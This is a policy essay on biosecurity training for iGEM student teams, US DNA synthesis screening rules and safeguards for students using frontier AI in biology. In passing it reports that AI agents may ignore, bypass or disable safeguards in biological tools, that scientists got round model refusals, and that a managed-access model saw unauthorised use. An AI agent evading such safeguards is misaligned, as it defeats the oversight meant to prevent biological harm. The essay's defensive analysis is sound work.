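Most iGEM students who stay in science will go on to work in laboratories that do not award medals for responsibility. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) suggests what they will find there, based on a survey of life scientists at a leading American university. In early 2022 the researchers contacted 347 scientists, all in laboratories that manipulate DNA or RNA in living things. They received 183 responses and removed 56 from people who had rushed or failed attention checks. Most of the remaining 127 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 27 were faculty.

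Most participants answered questions about only one of three risks: accidents, deliberate misuse, or the release of information that others could use to do harm. They said how often they considered that risk in their own laboratory's work and how often a typical scientist in their field should. Comparing the two answers shows whether participants meet their own standard.

| | Accidents | Deliberate misuse | Harmful release of information |
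|---|---|---|---|
| Had formal training on the risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Felt unofficially responsible for considering it | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Faculty who met their own standard | 3 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Other researchers who met their own standard | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

Only one in 24 non-faculty respondents considered misuse as often as they thought a typical colleague should. The most common answer was never or almost never. Because the groups are very small, the true share could plausibly be as high as one in five, which would still be low. Most people accepted responsibility for these risks, so the neglect does not seem to come from thinking they are someone else's job.

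Career pressure is one possible explanation. Only seven participants thought it encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought it discouraged them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 would mean no effect, the average answers for the three risks were between 2.85 and 3.06. Scientists who spend time thinking about misuse have less time for their next publication and are rarely rewarded for it.

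iGEM students face a smaller version of this conflict. At Wageningen they can earn course credits for their research, but Garcia Morales and colleagues cannot offer full credit for talking to outsiders or building the website. They also warn supervisors that such work costs the team a few days in the laboratory, and advise them to allow it. Medals compensate students for some of this time, and a university could do the same by giving credit for it.

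The survey is limited evidence because it covers one university and people may misjudge how often they think about something. Most participants also believed their own laboratory could do little or no harm. If they were right, they had good reason to think about misuse less often than a typical scientist should. Greene and colleagues suspect that some underestimate the danger, since most had no training on harmful information and rarely or never discussed it in laboratory meetings. They also expect that people who ignored the invitation care even less about the subject than those who took part.

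### What training can change

The survey gives some reason to doubt that more training is the remedy. Most of the researchers below faculty level had been trained on accidents, but only 4 of 19 met their own standard. Most faculty had received no formal training even on accidents, yet they did somewhat better. Faculty are also older and more experienced, and they strongly agreed that considering these risks was officially part of their job, while opinions among the others were mixed. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are tiny and people weren't randomly assigned to training, but it suggests that a team should give someone official responsibility for safety as well as training.

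A course can easily improve test scores without changing what anyone does in the laboratory. Students who can define dual-use research in a quiz at the end of a workshop may still fail to recognise it in their own project four months later. Asking people to reflect may not be enough either. In the experiment with iGEM reviewers and participants, detailed questions about possible harms did not change the students' average risk rating.

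iGEM is large enough to test its own training. It could invite half of its teams, chosen by lot, to a workshop in April and the other half in June. In May it could compare how many teams in each half had asked a safety question or changed their plans. Every team would get the workshop in the end, so nobody would lose much. To find out how long the effect lasts, iGEM could check the final safety forms in autumn for risks that teams had noticed without a reviewer's help. By then both halves would have had the workshop, so it would have to compare them with teams from earlier seasons, which is weaker evidence.

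Longer-term effects are harder to measure. In December 2025, former iGEM participants attended a workshop in Paris on governing new biotechnologies, held by the UK and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Several of them told iGEM that the competition had shaped their sense of responsibility. One called it her "first real introduction" to the idea that biotechnology cannot develop in isolation from society. Her account may well be accurate, but iGEM chose the delegation and published the comments, and it was unlikely to invite people who forgot about Human Practices after getting their medal.

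A better study would follow everyone who took part in a given season and compare them with similar students who did not. Wageningen's recruitment could provide a comparison group, because far more students come to the first meeting than end up on the team. Researchers could ask both groups five years later whether they had ever raised a safety concern at work or changed an experiment because of one. The students who stayed were probably more committed from the start, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be more informative than testimonials.

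### A training plan for a group that changes every year

The plan below takes each member of a student group about seven hours over a season. The times are estimates, and a group with riskier projects would need more.

| When | What members do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the team has formed | Learn the main kinds of risk, the group's rules and whom to contact | 1 hour |
| Before choosing a project | Go through a short checklist for each idea | 1 hour |
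| Before the practical work starts | Work through three real cases | 2 hours |
| Every week of a six-month season | Ask what has changed and update the log | 5 minutes a week, about 2 hours in all |
| Before the team breaks up | Prepare the handover | 1 hour |

The first session should cover misuse and harmful information as well as accidents, and it should include harms beyond human health. Greene and colleagues asked 17 scientists about possible targets of harm, and 82 per cent had considered the public, but far fewer had considered crops, farm animals or physical materials. Students also need the name of a person to call, and that person should introduce themselves at the session, because it is easier to contact somebody you have met.

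Greene and colleagues recommend telling trainees that most of their colleagues also feel responsible for managing risks. A group's organiser can do this in five minutes by polling members anonymously on whether they would want a teammate to speak up about a risk, even if it delayed the project, and then showing them the results. If nearly everyone says yes, a nervous first-year student has less reason to keep quiet. If many say no, the organiser has found a problem to address.

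A group should go through the checklist before it chooses a project, because changes are easiest then. Survey participants rated the burden of dealing with harmful information at 2.39 out of 5 during research design and 3.29 during write-up. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office offers a free checklist for life scientists, the Dual-Use Quickscan. Most ideas should pass quickly, and the group can spend its time on the one or two that do not. If the group votes on its final idea, each proposal could include a page on who might get hurt and what the team would do about it.

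For practice, real cases are better than invented ones because students can find out what happened. Three from iGEM cover different skills:

- Members read what the Minnesota team planned in June 2016, without the outcome, and write down what they would have asked.
- They get the European team's message and check-in form on *Salmonella*, and have to notice that the two name different types of the bacterium.
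- They read a summary of the Bielefeld recycling project and suggest changes that would make it harder to misuse.

Members should write their answers alone before discussing them, as on a review panel. Each case should end with a task, such as drafting the team's email to a reviewer. Admitting to a stranger that one's project may be dangerous is much harder than knowing that one ought to ask for help, and these tasks let students practise that admission while nothing is at stake.

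A fixed weekly question keeps members thinking about safety during the season, but some events should trigger a longer discussion. Greene and colleagues suggest considering accidents when new equipment arrives, misuse when a new member joins, and harmful information when a new project idea takes shape. One member should be officially responsible for raising these questions and keeping the log. Garcia Morales and colleagues advise against creating too many specialised roles because they dilute responsibility, so this safety lead should keep the other members involved by having them answer the questions.

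The handover has to work even if no student returns. Suppose that a team has 12 members and that each has a 10 per cent chance of coming back the next year. The chance that none of them does is:

0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times = 0.28, or 28 per cent

On these assumptions, the group would start from scratch in more than one year in four. Supervisors are therefore the natural people to keep the records. At Wageningen they are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, often with iGEM experience, and they keep a list of contacts who have helped earlier teams. Some former students return as supervisors. But doctoral students leave too, so at least two people should know where the records are.

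Good records allow a new team to build on an earlier team's work. In 2015 a team from the College of William and Mary in Virginia wrote a booklet of cheap classroom activities on synthetic biology. The college's 2018 team worked with the state's education department on a new curriculum standard that included the subject's ethical implications. A team called Lambert continued its predecessors' project in 2021, starting from the feedback those predecessors had collected.

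The log is probably the most useful record for safety, including the advice the old team declined. Without the reasons for past decisions, new students may repeat a rejected experiment or waste weeks asking the same expert the same question. The old team should add its near misses, without names, and any unanswered questions. Two pages are enough, since few people read a long handover document.

New members also need a reason to open the log. In their first month, they could pick one decision from it and argue about whether they would make the same choice. If a former member can attend the discussion, they should describe a mistake from their own season and what happened after they reported it. This will teach new students more about how the group treats honest mistakes than a written promise would. A month later, the supervisor can ask each new member whom they would call if something went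 wrong, and repeat the first session for anyone who doesn't know.

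## Screening DNA orders

Students forget rules, misread them or never hear of them, but most teams have to buy DNA. A team that needs a gene outside iGEM's kit usually sends the sequence to a supplier. The supplier can check the order before making anything, whether or not the students have filed a check-in. This makes the order a checkpoint, a step that is more expensive or more trouble to avoid than to go through.

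The idea of screening DNA orders is about as old as iGEM's own safety rules. *Safety by design* cites a 2007 report on governing synthetic DNA, which judged screening by suppliers the most effective and practical way to reduce the risk of misuse.

### The two checks

Suppliers check the sequence and the customer. An order is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the building block of DNA. A typical gene is about a thousand letters long. Software compares the string with a database and flags the order if the closest match is to an organism or toxin that governments control.

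The supplier also finds out who is buying and whether they have a good reason to. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), by Diggans and Leproust of Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, describes the rules that the biggest companies share. These companies supply genes from controlled pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research", and they don't supply DNA that best matches smallpox to anyone.

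Suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer because a gene that is routine for a vaccine laboratory can be alarming in an order from a stranger with no laboratory.

When the software flags an order, a specialist reviews it. Many flags are false alarms, and Diggans and Leproust write that interpreting them generally takes a doctorate in bioinformatics. If the match is real, the supplier asks the customer what the DNA is for, then fills or refuses the order. Large suppliers also warn each other about orders that cause serious concern, so that a customer refused by one cannot simply go to another.

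If screening flagged a student team's order, the result would usually be an awkward email to the supervisor. The European team that wanted *Salmonella* genes in 2018 would probably have prompted one even if it had never written to iGEM. The Minnesota team probably would not have, because its organisms were on no list of pathogens. Screening is therefore better at catching forgotten paperwork than a new kind of hazard.

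### iGEM's own sequence checks

iGEM's partner suppliers include Twist and IDT, according to Daumiller and colleagues. But teams that use iGEM's own kit place no order for a supplier to screen, so iGEM has to check those parts itself.

Slides from 2019 by biosecu.re, a consultancy that has worked on iGEM's safety programme, say that the safety committee's duties include safety checks on the parts in iGEM's public catalogue. Next to project screening, the slides link to Archetype, a software tool from the DNA company SGI-DNA. Working with a commercial partner makes sense because a DNA company already has a use for such software, and a student competition would struggle to build its own.

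The slides do not give the number of parts that iGEM checked or flagged, so they are evidence that the checks existed but not that the checks caught anything. Even if iGEM flagged none, the result would be worth publishing, because thousands of students have used these parts and other communities want to know whether such a check is worth the effort.

### From a voluntary code to a federal rule

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the event that prompted private companies to act. By the mid-2000s screening software was available to suppliers, but using it was voluntary.

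After the *Guardian* bought its piece of smallpox DNA in 2006, the industry tried to write a common code but produced two. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how rival groups of companies developed these competing protocols in 2008 and 2009. One of the groups, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), later became the main body through which suppliers govern themselves. Membership is voluntary, as *Screening State of Play* notes. New members run a set of test sequences through their screening software to show that it works.

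The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, but it was weaker than what the companies had already agreed to and remained so for the next decade.

California's 2022 law on screening DNA orders binds one of the state's two public university systems but only makes a request of the other, according to the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. In April 2024, the White House made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal life sciences funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers mostly attested to their own screening. In May 2025, a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace this framework, and the replacement came 15 months after its deadline.

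Universities had to decide for themselves what to do in the meantime. Rutgers, for example, strongly recommended that its researchers buy from IGSC members.

On 3 June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to require screening for DNA orders and for the machines that make DNA (reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

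Both industries had something to gain. AI companies worry that their models could help someone design a dangerous organism, and screening makes another industry responsible for the last safeguard and its cost. DNA companies that already screen would no longer lose business to rivals that don't. These interests are no reason to dismiss the letter. Anthropic also proposed legal duties for AI developers in the same month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

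### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) or the machines that make them. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

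The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening, lists suppliers' duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will keep a public list of certified suppliers.

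The main change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier tests whether the screening works. NIST will send disguised test orders to suppliers and software makers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

Whether a student team falls under the policy depends on money, not on what the team is making:

- A team at an American university with federal life sciences funding is probably covered when it buys through the university. The position is less clear if a private sponsor pays. But one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a cautious university will apply the rule to everyone.
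- A community laboratory is not covered unless it has a federal life sciences grant or a share of one. The same goes for individuals and private companies.
- Most high school teams and most teams outside the United States are not covered either.

The policy may still affect teams it doesn't cover. Twist and IDT will presumably want certification, because so many of their customers depend on federal money. NTI points out that certified suppliers don't have to screen their private customers too, but separating them from the rest would take work, and a supplier would look foolish if a dangerous order got through unscreened.

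Under a new duty, the verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. NIST has not yet set the procedures. If a false alarm reaches an FBI agent before anyone asks the supervisor about it, students may learn to avoid unusual genes rather than ask about them.

### Ways round the checkpoint

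Screening covers one route to DNA, and student teams have several.

| How a team gets its DNA | Does a supplier screen it? | What else might catch a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a supplier that screens | Yes | iGEM's safety form |
| Order from a supplier that does not screen | No | iGEM's check-in, if the team realises that the supplier is not a trusted one |
| iGEM's kit of parts | No | iGEM's own checks on its parts |
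| Tube from another laboratory | No | iGEM's check-in |
| Benchtop synthesiser | Only if the machine has screening built in | Whoever runs the machine |

Samples from other laboratories may be the largest gap in screening. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), Gillum and Moritz, who have both run university biosafety programmes, estimate that a typical research laboratory has accumulated tens of thousands of pieces of engineered DNA. Records are often poor, and asking a colleague for a sample is usually quicker and cheaper than ordering one. The US health department recommends, in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, that people keep records when they pass on risky sequences, but few students who receive a sample will have read that guidance. iGEM's rule that teams must ask before they accept such material is useful because it covers transfers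 that suppliers never see.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The rule applies only to new machines. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a report in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that laboratories already own many older machines, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them.

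Some suppliers screen orders badly or not at all. Gillum and Moritz cite interviews in which suppliers differed widely in how sensitive their software was and when they called the police, even though most followed the IGSC's protocol. University purchasing rules are a weak defence against the worst suppliers. Researchers often pay with an institutional credit card, which usually bypasses approval, and those short of money choose the cheapest supplier.

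University biosafety offices can't do much to fill these gaps. They often have fewer than three full-time professionals, who also handle chemical safety, training and accidents. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT gene drive expert, expects the new policy to greatly increase their workload. NIST may be short of money too, since the policy gives it many tasks but no guaranteed budget.

Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, create a different problem because they can propose sequences that do not closely resemble any on a screening list. A 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers found gaps of this kind in screening software, and suppliers and software makers have since patched most of them. Google DeepMind has developed a way to put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests could help suppliers. The method is an early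 prototype and can only help with designs from tools that add the mark.

Gillum and Moritz conclude that screening is unlikely to stop a skilled and determined attacker, who could get the material in other ways. They fear it will draw attention away from training, inventories and incident reporting. They also note that nobody has documented a malicious incident with synthetic DNA. This could mean that screening has deterred people or that hardly anyone has tried. Esvelt and Drew Endy, the bioengineer who helped create iGEM, see the policy as real progress despite its gaps.

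The objection is weaker for student teams, which are much more likely to make a mistake than to plan an attack. A student who orders a toxin gene without realising what it is will not try to evade the supplier's screening.

### Who pays and who can go elsewhere

Suppliers pay for screening and pass on what they can to customers. The cost per order stays roughly the same while DNA gets cheaper, so screening becomes a larger share of the price. Suppose screening costs an average of $5 per order. On a $500 order this is 1 per cent of the price, which hardly anyone would notice. If the same DNA later costs $50, screening makes up 10 per cent, and a rival that skips it can offer a noticeable discount. Competition then gives suppliers a reason to drop screening, especially those with thin margins or few orders.

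Stricter screening adds to the work of reviewing flagged orders. *Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening Regulatory and Guidance Documentation* found that a wider definition of risky sequences, which the US health department had recommended, raised the number of flags 4.5-fold in one data set. With the same increase, a supplier that reviews 40 flagged orders a day at 15 minutes each would go from 10 hours of review a day to 45.

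Free software lowers part of the cost of screening, but a small supplier still needs somebody to deal with the orders it flags. Epstein and colleagues describe two free programs, one from SecureDNA and one from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. SecureDNA compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so customers do not reveal their designs and nobody can read the database as a list of dangerous sequences.

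The other remedy is to make suppliers lose customers if they skip screening. The new policy uses federal money to do this. In a 2024 podcast transcribed by Podchaser, the health security expert Tom Inglesby estimated that about three-quarters of American synthetic DNA customers have federal funding. If he is right, few suppliers can afford to lose all of these customers, though a supplier that sells only to private companies has little reason to comply. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects the policy to also influence foreign suppliers that want to sell to Americans. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

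A checkpoint can be useful before every supplier has joined. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that four in five suppliers screen and that each of these catches nine in ten dangerous orders. The chance that a randomly chosen supplier stops such an order is:

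0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 per cent

Someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63 per cent chance that at least one would fill the order and a 98 per cent chance that at least one would flag it. A flag therefore does much more good if the supplier tells the others or the authorities than if it only turns the customer away. These figures assume that suppliers make independent mistakes, which is too optimistic if they use the same software. They also assume that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers are lax, and Joshua and colleagues want to keep buyers from finding out.

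Their targets also include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers. This matters for safety as well as convenience, because customers frustrated by screening have a reason to avoid it. Students who wait three weeks for a harmless gene may well ask a friend for a sample from a lab freezer next time. Access controls on AI models carry the same risk, because users may be able to download another model for free.

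## Rules for student teams that use frontier AI tools

A DNA supplier sees a design only when someone orders the DNA to build it. With AI, students can do much of a project before they order anything, and some teams never order DNA. The risks of such a project may lie in software, a published list of designs, or an experiment that no one on the team fully understands.

### What AI changes in a student project

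iGEM teams have used AI since at least 2011, when a Chinese team used a neural network to predict how densely its bacteria would grow. In 2023, a French team built a voice-controlled assistant that ran experiments on laboratory equipment. *AI Development and Applications by the Future Leaders of Synthetic Biology* (El Moubayed, Flores and Selvarajah, 2024) lists more than a dozen such projects. Students can now get more done without specialist knowledge than they could then.

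Students can now produce useful designs without a laboratory. UC Santa Cruz (2025) reports an algorithm for adding spacers to DNA so that the rest of a design does not interfere with the part that has to bind a toxin. Later iGEM teams can use it. The algorithm is harmless, but it illustrates why software needs a different kind of review, since the team cannot know what other people will design with it.

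Protein design has also become easier. In December 2025 the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, an open-source biological design tool about ten times faster than its predecessor. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* from UA.News.

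That sounds low, but a student team needs only one design that works. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance, the chance that at least one in a batch of 20 would bind is:

1 − 0.89 multiplied by itself 20 times = 0.90, or 90 per cent

Students will probably do worse than this, because specialised models helped OpenAI supply sequences and choose candidates, and some targets are harder than others. A protein may also bind its target without doing anything useful. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that only laboratory tests can settle whether a designed protein works. Laboratory work is therefore still the slow part of most projects.

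AI agents, models that can plan and use other software by themselves, can also run biological design tools for students. Using such a tool used to require picking the right one, preparing the input files, typing commands, writing small programs and interpreting the output. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns in its July 2026 brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that agents could take over or explain each of these steps. The brief cites tests in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

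This mostly helps student teams, because beginners often lose weeks to installation problems. But the students may not know which tools the agent ran or what it changed. They also cannot rely on safeguards inside the tools. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable those safeguards, and it recommends logs, extra authorisation and human review for riskier work.

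### Plans that outgrow the team

Two controlled studies from early 2026 suggest that AI improves beginners' work on a computer much more than their work at the lab bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Beginners with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

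In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to work through a series of laboratory tasks from virus research, either with language models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four people) completed the main series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

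So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, now well out of date. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a survey of the field for NTI, Teran (2026) calls the early results of such studies mixed but considers them much more informative than written biology tests.

Neither study provides much evidence about iGEM students, who have a laboratory, a supervisor and several months. They are closer to the people with some technical background whom OpenAI and Anthropic singled out when they assessed their newest models in April 2026. Both companies concluded that the models could give such people meaningful help with dangerous biology, though not the equivalent of an expert's help with new catastrophic weapons.

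The more likely problem for a well-meaning team is a plan that none of its members could have written or can correct. Suppose an agent adds an enzyme to a protocol, and the students order it because the rest of the protocol looks right. If an accident happens, they may not recognise it. iGEM's judges question teams about their work, but only at the final. A supervisor could ask similar questions before the laboratory work starts, with laptops closed. If no member can explain what a step does and what would happen if it failed, the team should find someone who can or drop the step.

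### Less time to prepare

The Minnesota students presented their gene drive project 11 months after the paper that had proved the principle. The delay can be much shorter for work on a computer. Once RFdiffusion3 was out, anyone could download it and ask a coding agent to get it running the same day. Teran reports that agents have made the code behind biological tools more accessible and can also help write new tools. An experiment with living cells still takes most of a summer. There seem to be no figures on how quickly iGEM teams copy new discoveries.

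Models also change during a season. In spring 2026, OpenAI was releasing a new version of GPT-5 about every six weeks. At that pace, four more would have appeared between late April and mid-October, when teams finished their websites. A safety form from June may describe tools the team has since replaced. iGEM could ask teams to report what their AI tools are allowed to do, which changes less often than the name of the model.

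### What iGEM's rules say about AI

iGEM does not appear to have published a separate AI policy for its 2026 season. Some of its general rules cover AI, but they leave gaps.

The rules partly cover disclosure. The safety form that the Zhejiang team copied for its 2026 members asks students to list their AI tools. But a list of names reveals little about risk, since a team could use the same model to correct its English or to design a protein. The form on which teams state who did what had no place for AI in 2025. iGEM's judging handbook for that year describes three tables, for team members, outside people and institutions, and the project's timeline. An agent that wrote half the code would not obviously belong in any of them. UH iGEM's *Wiki & Documentation Strategy Guide* (2026) lists 16 pages for the Houston team's website, and none is about AI use.

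Software teams can enter a category called Software & AI, and they must file a safety form and pass the same basic review as other teams. Many of the form's questions concern organisms and laboratories, so a team that only writes code can answer them truthfully without revealing much. The most relevant rule is in the judging criteria for Human Practices. Teams are supposed to consider whether their techniques or knowledge could be misused, "no matter how remotely", and to change the project or find countermeasures. This rule applies equally to software, but judges check it in autumn, when the software is usually finished.

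No rule seems to require a team to send a check-in before it runs a biological design tool. If students have an AI-designed gene made, the usual rules for parts apply and the supplier may screen the order. If they only publish the sequence, neither check is guaranteed. iGEM could close this gap by adding a few computer-based activities, such as designing proteins based on those of dangerous pathogens, to the list of activities that need permission.

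iGEM's openness creates another difficulty. Judges may not consider material that a team keeps on outside websites. Several 2025 teams' tools on iGEM's *Explore projects* page carry a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, provided they credit the team. Students who decided to share a sensitive tool only with approved users might therefore get no credit for it. An easy solution would be to let judges see such a tool in private and describe it publicly in general terms.

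Professional protein designers have made rules for themselves. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, more than 170 leaders of research teams signed commitments in 2024. These include reporting worrying research and buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Students can't sign because only senior researchers are invited to, but a supervisor who has signed could apply the same commitments to the team.

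iGEM itself knew little about its teams' use of AI two years ago. El Moubayed and colleagues wrote of a "significant data gap" in 2024 and invited students to take part in a survey. Answers from the safety forms could now fill this gap every year, if iGEM published the totals.

### Safeguards from the student's side

Most students will first notice an AI company's safeguards when a model refuses to answer. Refusals are not very accurate. Researchers Teran interviewed suggested that safeguards often get in the way of harmless work. Yet about 90 per cent of the participants in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting information with dual-use potential. Both can be true because a model must infer a question's purpose from very little context.

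A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a project is dangerous, but it is a good reason to talk to someone. A model today might well refuse to help the European team that wanted *Salmonella* genes in 2018, although iGEM and the team's university approved the work. A sensible rule is for the team to write down the question, stop, and take it to the supervisor or to iGEM's safety staff. Students should not reword the question until a model answers, or move to a model without safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got round such safeguards, so some students may see their own supervisors do it.

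Some providers rely on users' promises. Anyone who uses the models and data of Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, accepts its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which requires safe and responsible use. Like the codes of the DIY biologists, the policy mainly informs people who already mean well, but it also gives the provider a clear reason to close an account.

Identity checks are more demanding. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models in their own software, and it accepted documents only from countries where it offered this service. A student team's supervisor or university would normally have to complete the check, but a team from a community laboratory may have nobody who can.

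The strictest safeguard is managed access, in which a provider gives a capability only to users it has identified or approved. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, this way in April 2026, with early partners including the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes who may get such access for work on defence against biological threats, including government laboratories, companies, non-profit organisations and "trusted academic groups" with enough expertise and oversight. OpenAI monitors the use and can limit or withdraw access. The plan does not mention student teams, though one might get access through a professor's research group.

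### Who gets shut out

These conditions favour people at rich, well-known institutions. A student in Boston may have a professor whose laboratory already has access, while an equally careful student in Nairobi may have to persuade a company that has never heard of her university. Students also learn less about a technology they cannot use. Teran notes that the most advanced biological AI is increasingly concentrated in programmes for approved corporate and institutional customers.

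It also matters who writes the conditions. iGEM's *A Declaration for Equitable Biosecurity* (2025) reports that members of its community called for leaders from the Global South to have real influence on biosecurity policy, not just to be present when it is discussed. They were not talking specifically about AI models, but the argument applies here too. Companies that consult only American and European experts could easily require documents that a good laboratory elsewhere does not have.

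The case for restrictions is that the most capable models could also help people who want to cause harm. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that tools that speed up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make biological weapons. A company that controls access to its model can cut off someone who abuses it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. And few students need the restricted capabilities. Most iGEM projects use harmless organisms, and free tools such as RFdiffusion3 are good enough for many design tasks.

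The free tools weaken the arguments both for and against exclusion. Excluded students lose less because they can use these tools instead, but so can a determined wrongdoer. Managed access can also fail to keep out unauthorised users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected security specialists access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, and reports of unauthorised use appeared within days.

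Restrictions seem justified for the few capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, even if they disadvantage some students. Restrictions that stop a model from discussing ordinary laboratory bacteria are much harder to justify. Providers should also judge applicants by their project and its supervision, and give less weight to the fame of their university.

iGEM could help with this because it already knows each team's supervisor, institution and plans. A provider could accept iGEM's approval as part of an application and open a model to one team, for one project and one season. This would help teams from little-known universities most. The committee would have to vouch for people it cannot watch, however, and a single bad case might end the arrangement for everyone. It would be safest to start with a few university teams whose projects clearly need the restricted model.

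### A one-page AI declaration

Several schools and contests already ask students to declare their use of AI. Teams in one 2026 university course must include a file with their code that follows the *GenAI Declaration Template*, which has sections for how they used AI and for evidence. COMAP (2025), which runs mathematical modelling contests, requires entrants to disclose every use, including automatic code completion. The International Science and Engineering Fair, a contest for younger students, sometimes asks for a log of prompts (*Generative AI Use Table*).

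Such declarations are mainly about honesty and credit, and show which work is the students' own. A team can be honest about having used AI and still have given an agent permission to order DNA, so a safety reviewer also needs to know what the agent was free to do and whether a competent person has checked the result.

The declaration below covers these points. The answers are from the aquarium team in the earlier example, whose *E. coli* change colour when the water has too much nitrate. In this version, the students use AI to make their sensor respond to lower nitrate levels.

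| Question | The aquarium team's answer | Answers that trigger review |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI models and tools do we use, through whose accounts, and has any of them refused a request? | A general-purpose model with a coding agent, through the university's account, and a free tool that predicts protein shapes. No refusals. | A model under managed access, a model with its safeguards removed, an account the supervisor cannot inspect, or any refusal on safety grounds |
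| What may an agent do without asking us? | Read papers, and write and run code in one folder. It has no passwords or payment details. | Order materials, control laboratory equipment, install new biological tools, contact people or publish anything |
| What has AI helped us to design? | 20 versions of a nitrate sensor from a harmless strain of *E. coli*, with up to three small changes in each | Anything based on a pathogen or toxin, anything meant to spread or survive outside the laboratory, or anything whose function we cannot explain |
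| Who has checked the designs, and how? | Two students explained every change to our supervisor without using AI. She compared the list with the White List before we ordered. | Nobody, only another AI model, or only the student who made the design |
| What will we publish? | The 20 sequences, our measurements, including failures, and the code for our graphs | A trained model, a general design tool, or designs we have not tested and do not understand |

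The student responsible for safety fills in the page before an agent gets access to anything, and the supervisor signs it. They update it when an answer changes and again before the website closes. None of the aquarium team's answers triggers a review, so the students can continue once the supervisor has signed.

Suppose that in August the team turns its method into a program that can redesign any sensor protein, and wants to publish it. This changes the last answer to "a general design tool", so a reviewer outside the team must review it. The reviewer would ask what else the program could design and whether free tools can already do the same. If free tools can, approval might take ten minutes. The UC Santa Cruz algorithm would trigger a review under the same rule and would almost certainly pass. If the program did something new and worrying, the team could still publish its sensor and withhold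 the program while the reviewer found an expert.

Connecting the agent to a supplier's ordering page to save time would be a more serious change, because a mistake in the code could then lead to a real order overnight. If the students did this, the reviewer should tell them to remove the connection and have a person place each order.

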